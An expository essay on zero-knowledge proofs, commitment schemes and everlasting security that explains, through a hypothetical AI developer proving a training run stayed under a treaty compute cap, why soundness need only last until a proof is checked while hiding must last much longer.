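# Why a proof must be sound only when it is checked, while the secrets behind it must stay hidden

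## Proofs, commitments and the four dates that matter

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure by which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. The prover should not be able to get a false claim accepted, and the verifier should not learn any of the prover's secrets. At least one of these guarantees normally depends on the belief that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. That belief can fail years later, when someone finds a faster method or builds a better computer. A failure after the check comes too late to help the prover get a false claim past the verifier, but it can still expose the secrets if anyone has kept the records.

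### A training run under an agreed limit

These dates may lie far apart in international agreements on artificial intelligence, for example. Several proposals would cap the computation used to train a model. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a hard limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer) per training run, a third of the 3×10^24 used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. States that accept a cap will want to check that others keep it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which include some form of cryptographic proof of training. Such proofs are attractive partly because open inspection may be unacceptable. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025),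 AI code could become some of the most sensitive information a government has, on a par with the location of its nuclear weapons.

Suppose a developer in State A has trained a large model and wants to show State B that the run stayed under 10^24 FLOP. The developer has kept a log of the run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls such a log a training transcript and gives it three parts: the settings needed to reproduce the run (including the random seed), the training data in the order of use, and a series of intermediate copies of the model's weights. A checker can work out the total computation from these. The developer seals the log, proves that the sealed log describes a run under the limit, and agrees to open parts of it if State B later has doubts. The developer's methods should stay secret for decades. Four dates matter in this case, and the years given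 for them are invented.

| Date | Event | Example |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | The developer hands State B a commitment to the log | January 2027 |
| t1 | State B checks the proof and accepts it | March 2027 |
| t2 | The developer opens part of the log for the last time | 2037 |
| t3 | The developer no longer needs secrecy | 2057 |

Most pieces of this arrangement exist in some form. In Shavit's design, the developer first reports only hashes (short fingerprints) of the transcript, and later supplies the contents inside an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. In ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the model's owner commits to data and weights, proves that they came from training, and later answers auditors' questions with further proofs. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a signed, append-only training log and tested it on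 language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, logging slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. They wanted to make research reproducible, not to police treaties, but the developer needs this kind of log.

The date t2 depends partly on policy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that firms might store sensitive data for verification for only a few days, especially if no discrepancy turns up. It also expects ambiguous findings, such as a suggestive report from a whistleblower, to trigger closer investigation. Such a report can arrive long after the run, so t2 is later in an agreement that puts more weight on reopening old cases.

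The case also idealises the proof. Shavit set cryptographic proofs aside in 2023 because they could not scale to the largest training runs, and Liu and Sharma still describe zero-knowledge proofs of training data as usually too slow to be practical. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports systems that prove each training step and fold the results into a single certificate for the whole run, so the kind of certificate State B would receive at t1 does exist, at smaller scale. Keeping the developer's methods secret is a separate difficulty. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, because the public rules for checking the proof encode it. To hide it, the developer would need a proof that treats the training code as part of the sealed log. A proof about the log also covers only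 the run in the log, so chip tracking and inspections are needed to find undeclared runs.

### Commitments

A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. To commit to data m, the developer draws a random string ρ and computes com = Commit(m; ρ). It sends com to State B and keeps m and ρ secret. To open the commitment later, it reveals both, and State B checks that Commit(m; ρ) equals com. The random string is needed for secrecy. If the developer simply hashed its learning rate without one, for example, State B could hash every plausible learning rate until one matched.

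Commitments are useful because they are hiding and binding, and *Zero-knowledge for all of NP* (Block, 2026) defines each property by a game. In the *hiding* game, an adversary picks two messages, the committer commits to one of them at random, and the adversary guesses which. The scheme is hiding if no adversary does noticeably better than a coin toss. In the *binding* game, the adversary is the committer and wins by producing one commitment with valid openings to two different messages. The scheme is binding if the probability of winning is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the keys and random strings grow longer. Hiding protects the developer, while binding protects State B, which might otherwise receive in 2032 a log that the developer wrote in 2031.

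The developer can open some entries of the log without opening the rest. To do this, it commits to each entry separately and combines the commitments in a Merkle tree, which hashes them together in pairs, level by level, until a single value remains. It then sends only that value. To reveal one entry, it supplies the entry, its random string and the few hashes that connect it to the value it sent. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training, uses Merkle openings in this way. Auditors pick intervals of the run only after the provider has committed, so the provider cannot tailor the record to the selection.

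### Guarantees against limited and unlimited adversaries

A proof system is *sound* if a prover cannot get a false claim accepted, except with negligible probability. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for language models, soundness prevents a trainer from swapping in weights other than the committed ones, or claiming a score that the committed weights do not reach. A proof system is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Formally, there must be a simulator, a program that can produce records of the exchange that look just like real ones without access to the secret. Since the verifier could have produced such records alone, it learns nothing more from the real exchange.

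Each of these properties comes in two strengths. A *computational* guarantee holds only while some mathematical problem remains too hard for the adversary. A *statistical* guarantee holds even against unlimited computing power, except with negligible probability; if that probability is zero, cryptographers call it *perfect*. When soundness is only computational, the procedure is strictly speaking an *argument* and not a proof. Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, introduced the distinction to clear up an apparent contradiction in the literature. One theorem said that perfect zero-knowledge protocols for the hardest problems in the class NP would have consequences that most theorists think false, and another theorem exhibited such a protocol. The two theorems meant different things by "protocol". The impossible object was a proof that withstands an all-powerful prover,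 and the one that existed was an argument. (Everyday usage, including the phrase "proof of training", ignores the difference.)

### One complete protocol

Manuel Blum's 1986 protocol is short enough to follow in full, and it shows where each guarantee comes from. It uses a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. A Hamilton cycle is a closed tour along the edges that visits every node exactly once. Finding one in a large graph can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. The prover wants to convince the verifier that they know a Hamilton cycle in a public graph G without revealing anything about its route.

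In *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, Blum (1987) describes the protocol using locked boxes. Commitments are the digital substitute for these boxes. The example graph here has five nodes, and each round has three moves.

1. **Commit.** The prover shuffles the names of the nodes and locks them in five boxes. For each of the ten pairs of boxes it locks a further box, containing 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 if not. The verifier receives all fifteen boxes.
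2. **Challenge.** The verifier tosses a coin and asks to see either the graph or the cycle.
3. **Partial opening.** If the request is for the graph, the prover opens all fifteen boxes, and the verifier checks that they describe G. If the request is for the cycle, the prover opens only the five pair boxes along its tour. The verifier sees five 1s that form a closed loop through all five positions, but the boxes with the names stay shut.

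Suppose the prover knows no Hamilton cycle in G. It can lock up an honest copy of G, which passes if the verifier asks for the graph and fails if the verifier asks for a cycle. Or it can lock up a different graph that contains a cycle, which passes only if the verifier asks for the cycle. If one set of boxes could pass both tests, the prover could undo the shuffle and turn the cycle in the boxes into a cycle in G. A cheating prover therefore has to guess the coin, and passes each round with probability at most 1/2. The chance of passing k rounds is at most 1/2^k, which is about one in a trillion for 40 rounds. This assumes binding, because a prover that could change the contents of a box after hearing the challenge would pass every round.

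Proving that the secret stays hidden from the verifier requires the simulator. Blum has the verifier play both roles. It tosses a coin to decide whether to lock up a shuffled copy of G or a bare five-node loop, then runs its own strategy to get a request. If the request fits what is in the boxes, the simulator keeps the round. If not, it rewinds and tries again, which takes two attempts per round on average. The finished record looks like a real one, even though nobody involved knew a cycle. This argument depends on the locks hiding what is in the boxes, because the bare loop has 0s where a shuffled copy of G might have 1s, and the verifier would otherwise notice. Blum ran the rounds one after another because he did not know how to make the simulation work when the prover sends the boxes for all rounds at once.

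The Hamilton cycle problem is NP-complete, so any claim with a reasonably short certificate that a machine can check translates into a claim that some graph has a Hamilton cycle. "This commitment contains a log of a run under 10^24 FLOP" is such a claim, with the log and its random string as the certificate. The translated graph would be impractically large, and working systems use far more efficient methods, but the translation shows that the developer's claim can in principle be proved this way.

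### Who depends on the assumption

Blum's three moves do not depend on how the boxes work inside. Any commitment that is both hiding and binding will do, and the designer has a choice, because a commitment can have one of those properties statistically and the other only computationally. (None can have both statistically.)

If the boxes are statistically binding, even a prover with unlimited computing power has to guess the coin. Block shows that the protocol is then a proof in the strict sense, with computational zero-knowledge. The developer carries the risk that someone keeps the record and later breaks the hiding. That person can take a single round in which the verifier asked for the cycle, open the boxes that hold the names, and read off the tour.

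If the boxes are statistically hiding, even a verifier with unlimited computing power learns practically nothing about their contents, but a prover who breaks the binding can change those contents at will and "prove" anything. The protocol is then an argument rather than a proof, and State B carries the risk. In *Perfect Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP Using Any One-Way Permutation*, Naor, Ostrovsky and colleagues (1998) built perfectly hiding boxes from any one-way permutation (a one-to-one scrambling that is easy to compute but hard to reverse), which gives perfect zero-knowledge arguments for every claim in NP.

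### From a live challenge to a stored proof

Blum's verifier has to be present to toss the coins, and cannot use a record of the exchange to convince anyone else, since a third party can't tell a genuine record from a simulated one. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed the need for a live challenge. The prover prepares the boxes for all rounds together, feeds them and the claim into a hash function, and uses the output bits as the coin tosses. Anyone can repeat the hash and check the openings, so the result is a file that the developer can store, publish or send to several governments. But a cheater can now keep changing the boxes in private until the hash produces challenges the cheater can answer. With forty rounds, this takes about a trillion attempts, which ordinary hardware can easily manage, so designers use many more rounds, typically enough to require around 2^128 attempts. Soundness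 then depends on the cheater's limited computing power and on the hash behaving like a source of random bits. A stored proof of this type is therefore always an argument, even if its boxes are statistically binding.

### The claim to test

Brassard and Crépeau saw computational zero-knowledge proofs and perfect zero-knowledge arguments as near mirror images, with one exception. A dishonest prover has to break the assumption while the protocol is running, whereas a dishonest verifier can work on the record afterwards for as long as it likes. For the developer, this difference determines how long each property must last. The commitments inside the proof no longer need to be binding once State B accepts it, but the commitment to the log must stay binding for as long as the developer may have to open it, and everything the developer sent must keep hiding what was never opened. Soundness must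 therefore last until t1, binding until t2, and hiding until t3.

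## Why a later break cannot forge a proof already checked

The argument that soundness only has to last until t1 goes back to Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988), in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*. They called cheating *real-time* if the cheater must finish it while the protocol is running, and *retroactive* if the cheater can do it afterwards by studying the record. In their example, an algorithm that factors large numbers in two weeks would ruin the protocol with one type of commitment but have no immediate consequence with another.

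### Two commitments from one formula

Both types of commitment in this example use the same formula. Let n be the product of two large primes, and let s be another number that both parties know. To commit to a bit b, the prover picks a random y and sends x = y²·s^b mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, so x is y² mod n for a 0 and y²·s mod n for a 1. To open the commitment, the prover reveals y. The two types differ in who picks n and s, and in whether s is a square modulo n.

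In the first type, the verifier picks n and a secret number t, and sets s = t² mod n. Since s is a square, y² and y²·s are both random squares, so the verifier cannot learn b from x, however much computing power it has. But a prover who finds t can open any commitment either way. If x = y², then y/t opens it as a 1, because (y/t)²·s = y². For example, if n = 77 and s = 23, then t can be 10, because 10² = 77 + 23. The prover commits to 0 with y = 5 and sends 25. Dividing 5 by 10 modulo 77 gives 39, and 39² × 23 also leaves the remainder 25. When n has several hundred digits, finding such a root is as hard as factoring n.

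In the second type, the prover picks n and a non-square s that nobody can distinguish from a square without the factors of n. Then x is a square exactly when b is 0, so the prover can never change the bit. But anyone who factors n can read it.

With the second type, a verifier who gets the two-week algorithm can factor n from an old record and read every commitment that the prover never opened. With the first type, a cheating prover needs t before it has to answer a challenge that it could not otherwise meet. Brassard and colleagues point out that finding t later would be of no use. They suggest that the prover ask the verifier to reveal t at the end, to confirm that s really was a square and that the commitments therefore hid everything. This is safe for the verifier because it has no more challenges to issue, so the prover can no longer use t to cheat.

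Brassard and Crépeau made the same point with a slower attack. Breaking the assumption in a few months on a Cray supercomputer would be bad news for computational zero-knowledge proofs but would have no real consequence for perfect zero-knowledge arguments. Naor and colleagues argued that it may be unreasonable to assume that nobody will ever break a given assumption, but the current state of the art can justify believing that nobody can break it in the next ten minutes. Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function*, gave the same reason for wanting such arguments and showed that they can be built from any function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

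The same reasoning applies outside zero-knowledge. The thesis *Theory and Practice of Secret Commitment* describes a competition in which many people submit sealed entries and only the winner has to open theirs. The organiser announces the winner soon after the deadline, so entrants have little time to find a way to change their entries, but the losers may want theirs to stay secret forever. The thesis recommends giving unconditional protection to whoever needs protection longest, which here means the losers. It adds that the scheme may then be able to use smaller keys, because there is so little time to cheat.

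### Soundness with a clock

The usual definition of computational soundness limits the prover to polynomial time but doesn't mention dates. Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, warn against reading too much into definitions of this kind. Such definitions treat everything that takes polynomial time as easy and everything else as hard, but a problem that is hard in this sense may still be easy at the key sizes people use. Restating soundness as a game with a clock helps to specify how long an assumption must hold.

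1. The clock starts when the prover learns the parameters of the protocol, such as n and s.
2. The prover computes, and exchanges messages with the verifier about a false claim.
3. The clock stops when the prover sends its last message.
4. The verifier applies its rule to the claim, its own coin tosses and the messages, and accepts or rejects.

The prover wins if the verifier accepts. The protocol is sound for a given clock and amount of hardware if no prover with that hardware wins with more than negligible probability. The verifier's decision is a function V(claim, coins, m₁, …, mₖ), where m₁ to mₖ are the messages. All its inputs exist by the time the clock stops, so nothing the prover computes afterwards can change the decision.

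Suppose the fastest attack takes 14 days to factor n. State B picks a new n and sends it to the developer at 10:00 on 1 March, and the exchange ends at 10:10. A cheating developer who starts factoring at once has done 1/2,016 of the work by then. It finishes at 10:00 on 15 March and could then open every commitment from the exchange both ways, but State B is no longer asking for answers. To cheat successfully, the developer would need to be 2,016 times faster, or to have 2,016 times as many machines if the work divides perfectly among them.

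For this to work, State B must pick a fresh n each time and reject late answers. If it uses the same n again on 20 March, the developer has had 19 days to break it and can pass every round of the second exchange, although the first exchange is still good. Damgård and Nielsen describe the parties choosing keys once and for all, which is convenient, but the developer can then start working on the keys for every later proof from that day. If a developer could claim a technical fault and answer a challenge two weeks late, it would also have all the time it needs.

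A short exchange is no protection if the prover can do most of the work in advance. In Bitcoin, for example, an owner spends coins by broadcasting a signed transaction, which usually reveals the owner's public key, and the network takes about ten minutes on average to record it. An attacker who computes the private key within that time can redirect the coins. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a sufficiently large quantum computer with fast components would need 18 or 23 minutes for the whole computation, depending on the design. But the first half depends only on parameters that all addresses share, so the attacker can complete it beforehand. Once a key appears, the rest takes about 9 or 12 minutes. Eleven machines prepared in this way could cut that by a further factor of 6.5.

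A dishonest prover has much longer than ten minutes to forge a stored proof, because it can work for as long as it likes before delivering the file. If the developer learns the parameters at the beginning of January 2027 and delivers its proof in March, a 14-day attack finishes weeks before delivery. Many systems use parameters that have been public for years. In an extreme case, which Babbush and colleagues call an on-setup attack, a single quantum computation on a protocol's fixed parameters produces a backdoor that anyone can then use on ordinary computers, so new proofs under those parameters can no longer be trusted.

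However, computation done after t1 still can't help forge a stored proof. State B needs an assumption that withstands everything the developer could have computed up to March 2027. It must trust that assumption to hold for much longer than ten minutes, but it doesn't have to forecast what computers will be able to do in 2057.

### The argument in four premises

Suppose that in 2035 someone publishes a way to break the assumption behind the proof that State B accepted in March 2027. State B can ignore the break if four things are true.

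1. Acceptance is a past event.
2. The prover could not break the assumption before it sent its last message.
3. The verifier knows when the prover made the proof.
4. Nobody later reopens anything that the proof depends on.

**Acceptance is a past event.** This excludes arrangements in which the verifier keeps checking. For example, a phone checks the manufacturer's signature on every software update, so a forger who can break the signature scheme in 2035 can get a malicious update installed then, however many genuine ones came before. An AI agreement could work the same way. If State B demands a new proof whenever the developer moves the model to another data centre, each demand has its own t1, and the proof system has to be sound on every one of those dates. A later break would not affect the proof accepted in March 2027, but State B could not rely on any proof it checked after the break.

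**The prover could not break the assumption in time.** State B can't observe this. A developer with a secret factoring method would behave exactly like an honest one. Brassard and colleagues noticed that the verifier therefore ends up believing one of two things: either the prover has what it claims to have, or it has "hot results on integer factoring". (If the prover's claim is that it has an efficient factoring algorithm, they add, the verifier needs no assumption at all.)

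The news of 2035 can change State B's confidence in the claim only by changing its estimate of q, the probability that a cheating developer could already break the assumption by March 2027. Let ε be the chance that a false proof passes by luck. State B then accepts a false claim with probability at most about q + ε. It always accepts a true claim with an honest proof, so acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at least 1/(q + ε). Designers can make ε as small as 2^−128, so in practice only q matters. If State B puts q at 0.1 percent, the factor is about 1,000.

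Publication in 2035 cannot help the developer retroactively, but it may give State B evidence about what the developer could do in 2027. If the method is simple and runs on ordinary computers, State B may decide that the developer could well have found it earlier and raise q to, say, 2 percent, which lowers the factor to 50. The arrival of a large quantum computer in 2035 should raise q much less, since building such a machine eight years early and in secret would take far more than a clever idea.

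The value of q also depends on who the prover is. In *Certified-Everlasting Quantum NIZK Proofs*, Pappu (2025) accepts the usual view that soundness only has to hold during the protocol, but notes that the opposite choice of guarantees may be better when the prover is a large corporation with ways to speed up an attack and the verifier is an ordinary user. Statistical soundness would protect the user from the corporation's resources. A frontier AI developer backed by State A's intelligence services resembles this corporation, so State B should not estimate q from published attacks alone. With statistical soundness, however, the developer's secrets depend on an assumption, and Pappu points out that even a weak verifier might sell its record to a powerful rival.

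A less demanding precaution, if the commitments are statistically hiding, is for the verifier to ask the prover to run the protocol twice, once with commitments based on factoring and once with commitments based on the discrete logarithm problem. To cheat, the prover must then solve both problems in time, and the secrets are as safe as before. Brassard and colleagues warn that with statistically binding commitments the same repetition makes the secret less safe, because the verifier can learn it by solving either problem. Running the protocol twice helps against a mathematical discovery that affects only one of the two problems, but it does little against a quantum computer, which would solve both.

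This premise can also fail without an attack on the assumption. A bug in the verifier's software or a leaked secret from the set-up would let the developer cheat before t1 without solving any hard problem, and State B might learn of it only years later.

**The verifier knows when the prover made the proof.** This rules out backdating. From 2035 on, anyone who can break the assumption can produce a false proof and date it March 2027. State B is protected as long as it kept the file it received, or a fingerprint of it, with a reliable record of the date. If a change of government scatters the archive and the developer supplies another copy, State B cannot tell whether that copy is the proof it accepted.

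**Nobody reopens anything that the proof depends on.** In the usual argument, as Haitner and colleagues state it, larger protocols typically need binding for the commitments the prover opens during the protocol and hiding for those it leaves shut. The boxes in Blum's protocol fit this description. The commitment to the developer's training log does not, because the developer may have to open parts of it until 2037. If binding fails in 2032, the developer can still point to the proof that State B accepted in 2027, but it can answer any new question about the run with invented entries.

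In the running case, State B largely controls whether the first and third premises hold, because it decides what counts as acceptance and can keep good records. The second premise is a judgment about the developer's abilities in early 2027. The fourth is false for the log by design, so the argument covers the proof of March 2027 but not the openings that follow it.

### Whether the claim was true and whether the file still convinces

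The four premises support the statement "proofs made before the break remain valid" only in the sense that the claims were true and the verifiers who accepted them at the time still have good reason to believe so. They do not support the other possible meaning, that someone who first sees the stored files after the break can still be convinced by them.

Even when no assumption has failed, the record of a live exchange is useless as evidence to a third country from the start, because State B could have simulated it. Simulation is especially easy with the factoring-based commitments described above, since State B knows t and can open commitments it made itself either way. This does not weaken State B's own conviction.

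In other cases, a verifier can use a record to convince outsiders, but only while an assumption holds. Brassard and colleagues describe a case where the commitments are based on discrete logarithms and the prover runs all rounds at once. The verifier builds its own parameter from the number 2 by a fixed recipe and uses a one-way function to choose its challenges. It can then show the record to others as evidence, because there is no obvious way to fabricate it without knowing either the prover's secret or the discrete logarithm of 2. Once somebody can compute that logarithm, fabrication becomes easy. The original verifier remains convinced but can no longer use the record to convince anyone new.

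When State B accepted the developer's file in 2027, the probability of receiving a valid file for a false claim was at most about q + ε. Someone who finds an undated copy in 2040, after the break, must allow that anyone could have made it. A valid file is then about as likely for a false claim as for a true one, so finding it should not change the odds that the claim is true. The break does not change how much computation the training run used, but the newcomer needs other evidence connecting the file to 2027 to believe the developer's claim.

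### Digital signatures

The same reasoning applies to digital signatures. A signer signs with a private key, and others check the signature with a public key. Someone who learns in 2040 to compute private keys from public ones can forge the signer's signature from then on. But a buyer who received a signed contract in 2027 and recorded when it arrived still knows that the signature is genuine, because nobody could have forged it at the time.

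Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who also works for the venture capital firm a16z, argues in a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* (December 2025) that anyone with long-lived secrets should change their encryption now, because an attacker can collect encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a large quantum computer exists. A signature contains no secret message to decrypt later, and one known to have been made before the machine arrived cannot be a forgery. Thaler extends this to zkSNARKs, a widely used family of short, non-interactive zero-knowledge arguments. Many of them depend on elliptic curves, which a quantum computer would break, but a proof made before the machine arrives remains trustworthy because attackers cannot yet find convincing proofs of false statements.

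The extension is natural, since Thaler regards a signature as a very simple zkSNARK for the claim "I know the private key for this public key, and I authorised this message". But it needs the same premises. Thaler explicitly states the third for signatures, that one must know the signature is old enough. Thaler goes further by calling the statement behind such an old proof definitely true. That takes the second premise for granted, even though a bug can let a false proof through on the day of the check, and Thaler warns in the same article that bugs will be a far bigger risk to zkSNARKs than quantum computers for years to come.

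Thaler concluded that there was no need to rush to replace signatures, because a quantum computer able to break elliptic curves was highly unlikely in the 2020s and the alternatives had drawbacks. Hash-based signatures take up 7 to 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for the elliptic-curve signatures in use today. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, was drafting an article with similar advice but abandoned it after new estimates of what an attack would require shortened the schedule. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) instead called for starting to replace signatures at once and finishing by 2029 rather than 2035.

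The disagreement is about when the machine will arrive, so it affects signatures and proofs checked after that date, not those already accepted. If State B checks an elliptic-curve proof in March 2027, it assumes no such machine exists by then, which is compatible with both views. If the agreement calls for another proof in 2031, the developer would switch to a post-quantum system first under Valsorda's schedule.

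## How a later break exposes old secrets, and how long secrecy must last

A quantum computer built in 2035 would come too late to forge the proof State B accepted in March 2027, but it could still expose any secret in the proof's record that only a computational assumption protects. A small round of Blum's protocol shows how.

### Reading an old record

Suppose the public graph G has nodes A to E, and the prover's secret tour is A–C–E–B–D–A. In one round the prover locks the names D, A, E, C and B in boxes 1 to 5, in that order. The verifier asks for the cycle, so the prover opens the pair boxes 1–2, 2–4, 4–3, 3–5 and 5–1. The verifier sees a loop through all five positions, but this doesn't reveal the tour while the boxes with the names stay shut.

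Suppose the boxes use commitments in which the prover picks n and commits to each bit by sending a value that is a square modulo n exactly when the bit is 0. Each of the five names takes three bits, so the verifier's record contains fifteen unopened values for the names. If somebody with a copy of the record factors n in 2035, they can test which of the fifteen values are squares and read the names. They can then follow the loop from box 2 to get A, C, E, B, D.

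In 40 rounds the verifier asks for the cycle about 20 times, and the attacker needs only one of those rounds. Reading the boxes is also far easier than finding a tour from scratch, which may be hopeless in a graph with a million nodes. The attacker only has to test about 20 million values, and can then use the tour to recover the original secret. Barak, Kalai and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the works of Avi Wigderson*, using map colouring as the graph problem, that anyone with a solution for the graph can efficiently turn it into a certificate for the original claim. In the developer's case, that certificate contains the training log.

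This is consistent with the guarantee that the protocol gave in 2027. Computational zero-knowledge allows real and simulated records to differ as long as no feasible computation can tell them apart. Anyone who can open the boxes will notice the simulator's bare loops.

### Why a statistically zero-knowledge record stays safe

The same attack fails with the other type of commitment, where the verifier picks n. Someone who factors n in 2035 finds that every unopened box can be validly opened as either a 0 or a 1. The record therefore fits all 120 ways of putting five names into five boxes equally well. Combined with the visible loop, these assignments produce each of the 12 possible tours through five nodes exactly ten times. The attacker can rule out the tours that use edges missing from G, but could have done that without the record.

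The general argument compares the real record R with the simulator's record S, which depends only on the public claim. Statistical zero-knowledge means that for every test, however long it takes to run,

|Pr[test(R) = 1] − Pr[test(S) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is negligible. If an attacker could extract the secret from real records with probability p, the same attacker could extract it with probability at least p − ε from simulated records, which nobody needed the secret to make. Better computers let the attacker run more tests, but the inequality already covers all of them. With ε = 2^−128, even a billion proofs about the same secret would add only about 2^−98 to the attacker's chances.

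However, this does not protect information that the claim itself determines. The developer's claim is that a particular commitment contains a log of a run under 10^24 FLOP. If that commitment is only computationally hiding, an attacker in 2035 can ignore the proof and recover the log from the commitment. The developer therefore needs statistical hiding in both the proof and the commitment to the log.

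### Everlasting security

Cryptographers call a protocol *everlastingly secure* if it withstands an adversary who has limited computing power while the protocol runs and unlimited computing power afterwards. The definition in *Everlasting Multi-Party Computation* (Unruh, 2013) amounts to a game with two phases.

1. **During the protocol.** A referee tosses a coin and lets the adversary take part either in the real protocol or in an ideal version, where a simulator produces the messages without the secrets. The adversary has limited computing power, may cheat, and saves whatever it likes.
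2. **After the protocol.** The adversary can send no more messages but now has unlimited computing power. It studies what it saved and guesses which version it took part in.

The protocol is everlastingly secure if no adversary guesses correctly with probability noticeably above 1/2. The same definition would give ordinary computational security if the adversary stayed limited in the second phase, and unconditional security, which is impossible for many tasks, if the adversary were unlimited in both phases. *The Quantum Decoherence Model* (2026) studies a variant in which the adversary also stays limited for some time after the run.

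Statistically hiding commitments are everlastingly secure by themselves, provided that nobody opens them after the protocol ends. But Unruh warns that combining protocols can destroy this property. In *oblivious transfer*, a sender offers two messages, and a receiver takes one without learning the other or revealing which it took. Quantum protocols can build this from an unconditionally secure commitment, but a statistically hiding commitment can't give an everlasting version, because one party can obey every rule during the run, compute without limit afterwards, and then guess the other party's input. The developer should therefore ask for a security proof that covers the whole exchange with State B, including the signatures and the communication channel.

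### Harvest now, decrypt later

The practical version of the two-phase attack, which Thaler warned about, is usually called *harvest now, decrypt later*. An eavesdropper stores encrypted traffic until they can decrypt it, and the victim may never find out that a copy exists.

This attack can expose the developer's secrets even if the proof is perfectly zero-knowledge, because the developer also sends those secrets in other encrypted messages. Whenever the developer opens part of the log for State B, it sends the entries over an encrypted link. A third country that copies this traffic can read the entries if the encryption is later broken. The developer also moves the whole log between its own data centres and backup sites. If State B's intelligence service copies that traffic, it can eventually read everything the developer declined to open, without attacking the commitment or the proof.

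In some systems, the claim being proved includes the ciphertext. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, an article on the Ethereum research forum, describes private payments in which the sender encrypts the details for a designated auditor and proves in zero knowledge that the encryption is correct. Both the proof and the ciphertext go on a public ledger, so an attacker doesn't need to intercept anything. If the encryption fails, the community can switch to a better method for new payments, but it cannot re-encrypt the old ones. It can partly repair the damage from forged signatures by freezing accounts and replacing keys. An AI agreement that kept encrypted logs in a shared registry for future inspectors would have the same weakness as the ledger.

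The article also notes that Chrome, Apple's iMessage, Amazon's cloud service and Cloudflare already use post-quantum key exchange, while post-quantum signatures on public websites are still rare. Thaler recommends adopting the two in this order.

### Votes that must stay secret forever

Designers of electronic elections faced this problem well before anyone proposed proofs of training. To let anyone check the count, the organisers must publish information about each vote, which may remain available forever. Moran and Naor (2006), in *Receipt-Free Universally-Verifiable Voting with Everlasting Privacy*, observe that assumptions protecting an election's integrity need to hold only during the election, while those protecting privacy must hold forever. They add that the prospect of a future break can do harm before the break happens. Adi Shamir had estimated that existing public-key systems would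 remain secure for less than thirty years, and a voter who believes this may give in to threats today, even if the estimate is too pessimistic.

Moran and Naor's system publishes statistically hiding commitments to the votes. The voter enters the vote in a polling booth, which they model as a channel that nobody can tap, so an eavesdropper has no ciphertext to harvest. Internet voting has no booth. Demirel, van de Graaf and Araújo (2012), in *Improving Helios with Everlasting Privacy Towards the Public*, therefore split the information in two. The voter's browser publishes a Pedersen commitment

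u = α^s · β^t,

where α and β are public, t is the vote (0 or 1) and s is random. If β = α^k, then a commitment to 0 with random value s is also a commitment to 1 with random value s − k. An attacker who computes k in 2050 learns only that u could contain either vote.

The organisers can still count the votes. If three voters choose t = 1, 0 and 1 with s = 5, 8 and 2, the product of their commitments is α^15 · β^2. The server announces two votes in favour and the number 15, and everyone can check both against the product. To provide these totals, each browser encrypts its s and t and sends them over a separate private channel, and a group of trustees decrypts only the sums. The count is reliable as long as the server can't compute the discrete logarithm linking α and β before it publishes the totals.

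The published commitments never reveal who voted for whom, but the encrypted values on the private channel might. An outsider who copied them can read the votes after breaking the encryption, and so can the server, which received them legitimately. Haines, Mosaheb and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 25 protocols and found that most aim for *practical* everlasting privacy, which protects voters against a future attacker who has all the public data but did not monitor the whole network. The scheme in *Enhanced Anonymous Credentials for E-Voting Systems* (2025) likewise needs a server that discards the openings after using them.

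These conditions may be reasonable for a university election, but they are much harder to accept for an agreement between rival states, whose intelligence services routinely monitor networks.

### Securing the channel

Public-key encryption cannot provide everlasting secrecy, because the public key determines the private key. An attacker with unlimited computing power can compute the private key and decrypt everything. Encryption with a shared secret key can provide everlasting secrecy, but Unruh notes that the key must be as long as the messages. The developer and State B therefore have two ways to get everlasting secrecy, and a third option that is more convenient but weaker.

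They can avoid the network altogether by having an inspector from State B read the opened entries in a guarded room, which would serve the same purpose as the polling booth. Or a courier could deliver a drive of random bits in advance, and the developer could encrypt each opening by combining it with bits from the drive, using each bit only once. A one-terabyte drive would protect one terabyte of openings. Both sides would have to guard the drives and erase the used parts.

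Quantum key distribution creates such a key over a distance. The two sides exchange quantum signals and derive random bits that even an unlimited eavesdropper cannot learn. They must also authenticate their ordinary messages, for example with digital signatures, so that an impostor cannot sit between them. Unruh proves that the combination is everlastingly secure, because breaking the signatures after the exchange does not reveal the key. But the equipment must behave as the theory assumes. Portmann and Renner (2021), in *Security in quantum cryptography*, give the example of a light source that sometimes emits two photons instead of one, which leaves a spare for the eavesdropper. Chakraborty (2026), in *From Claws to Conferences*, removes much of the need to trust the equipment by assuming that a mathematical problem stays hard during the exchange. That protocol stops producing key once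 more than about one test in a trillion fails, so Chakraborty presents it as a proof of principle.

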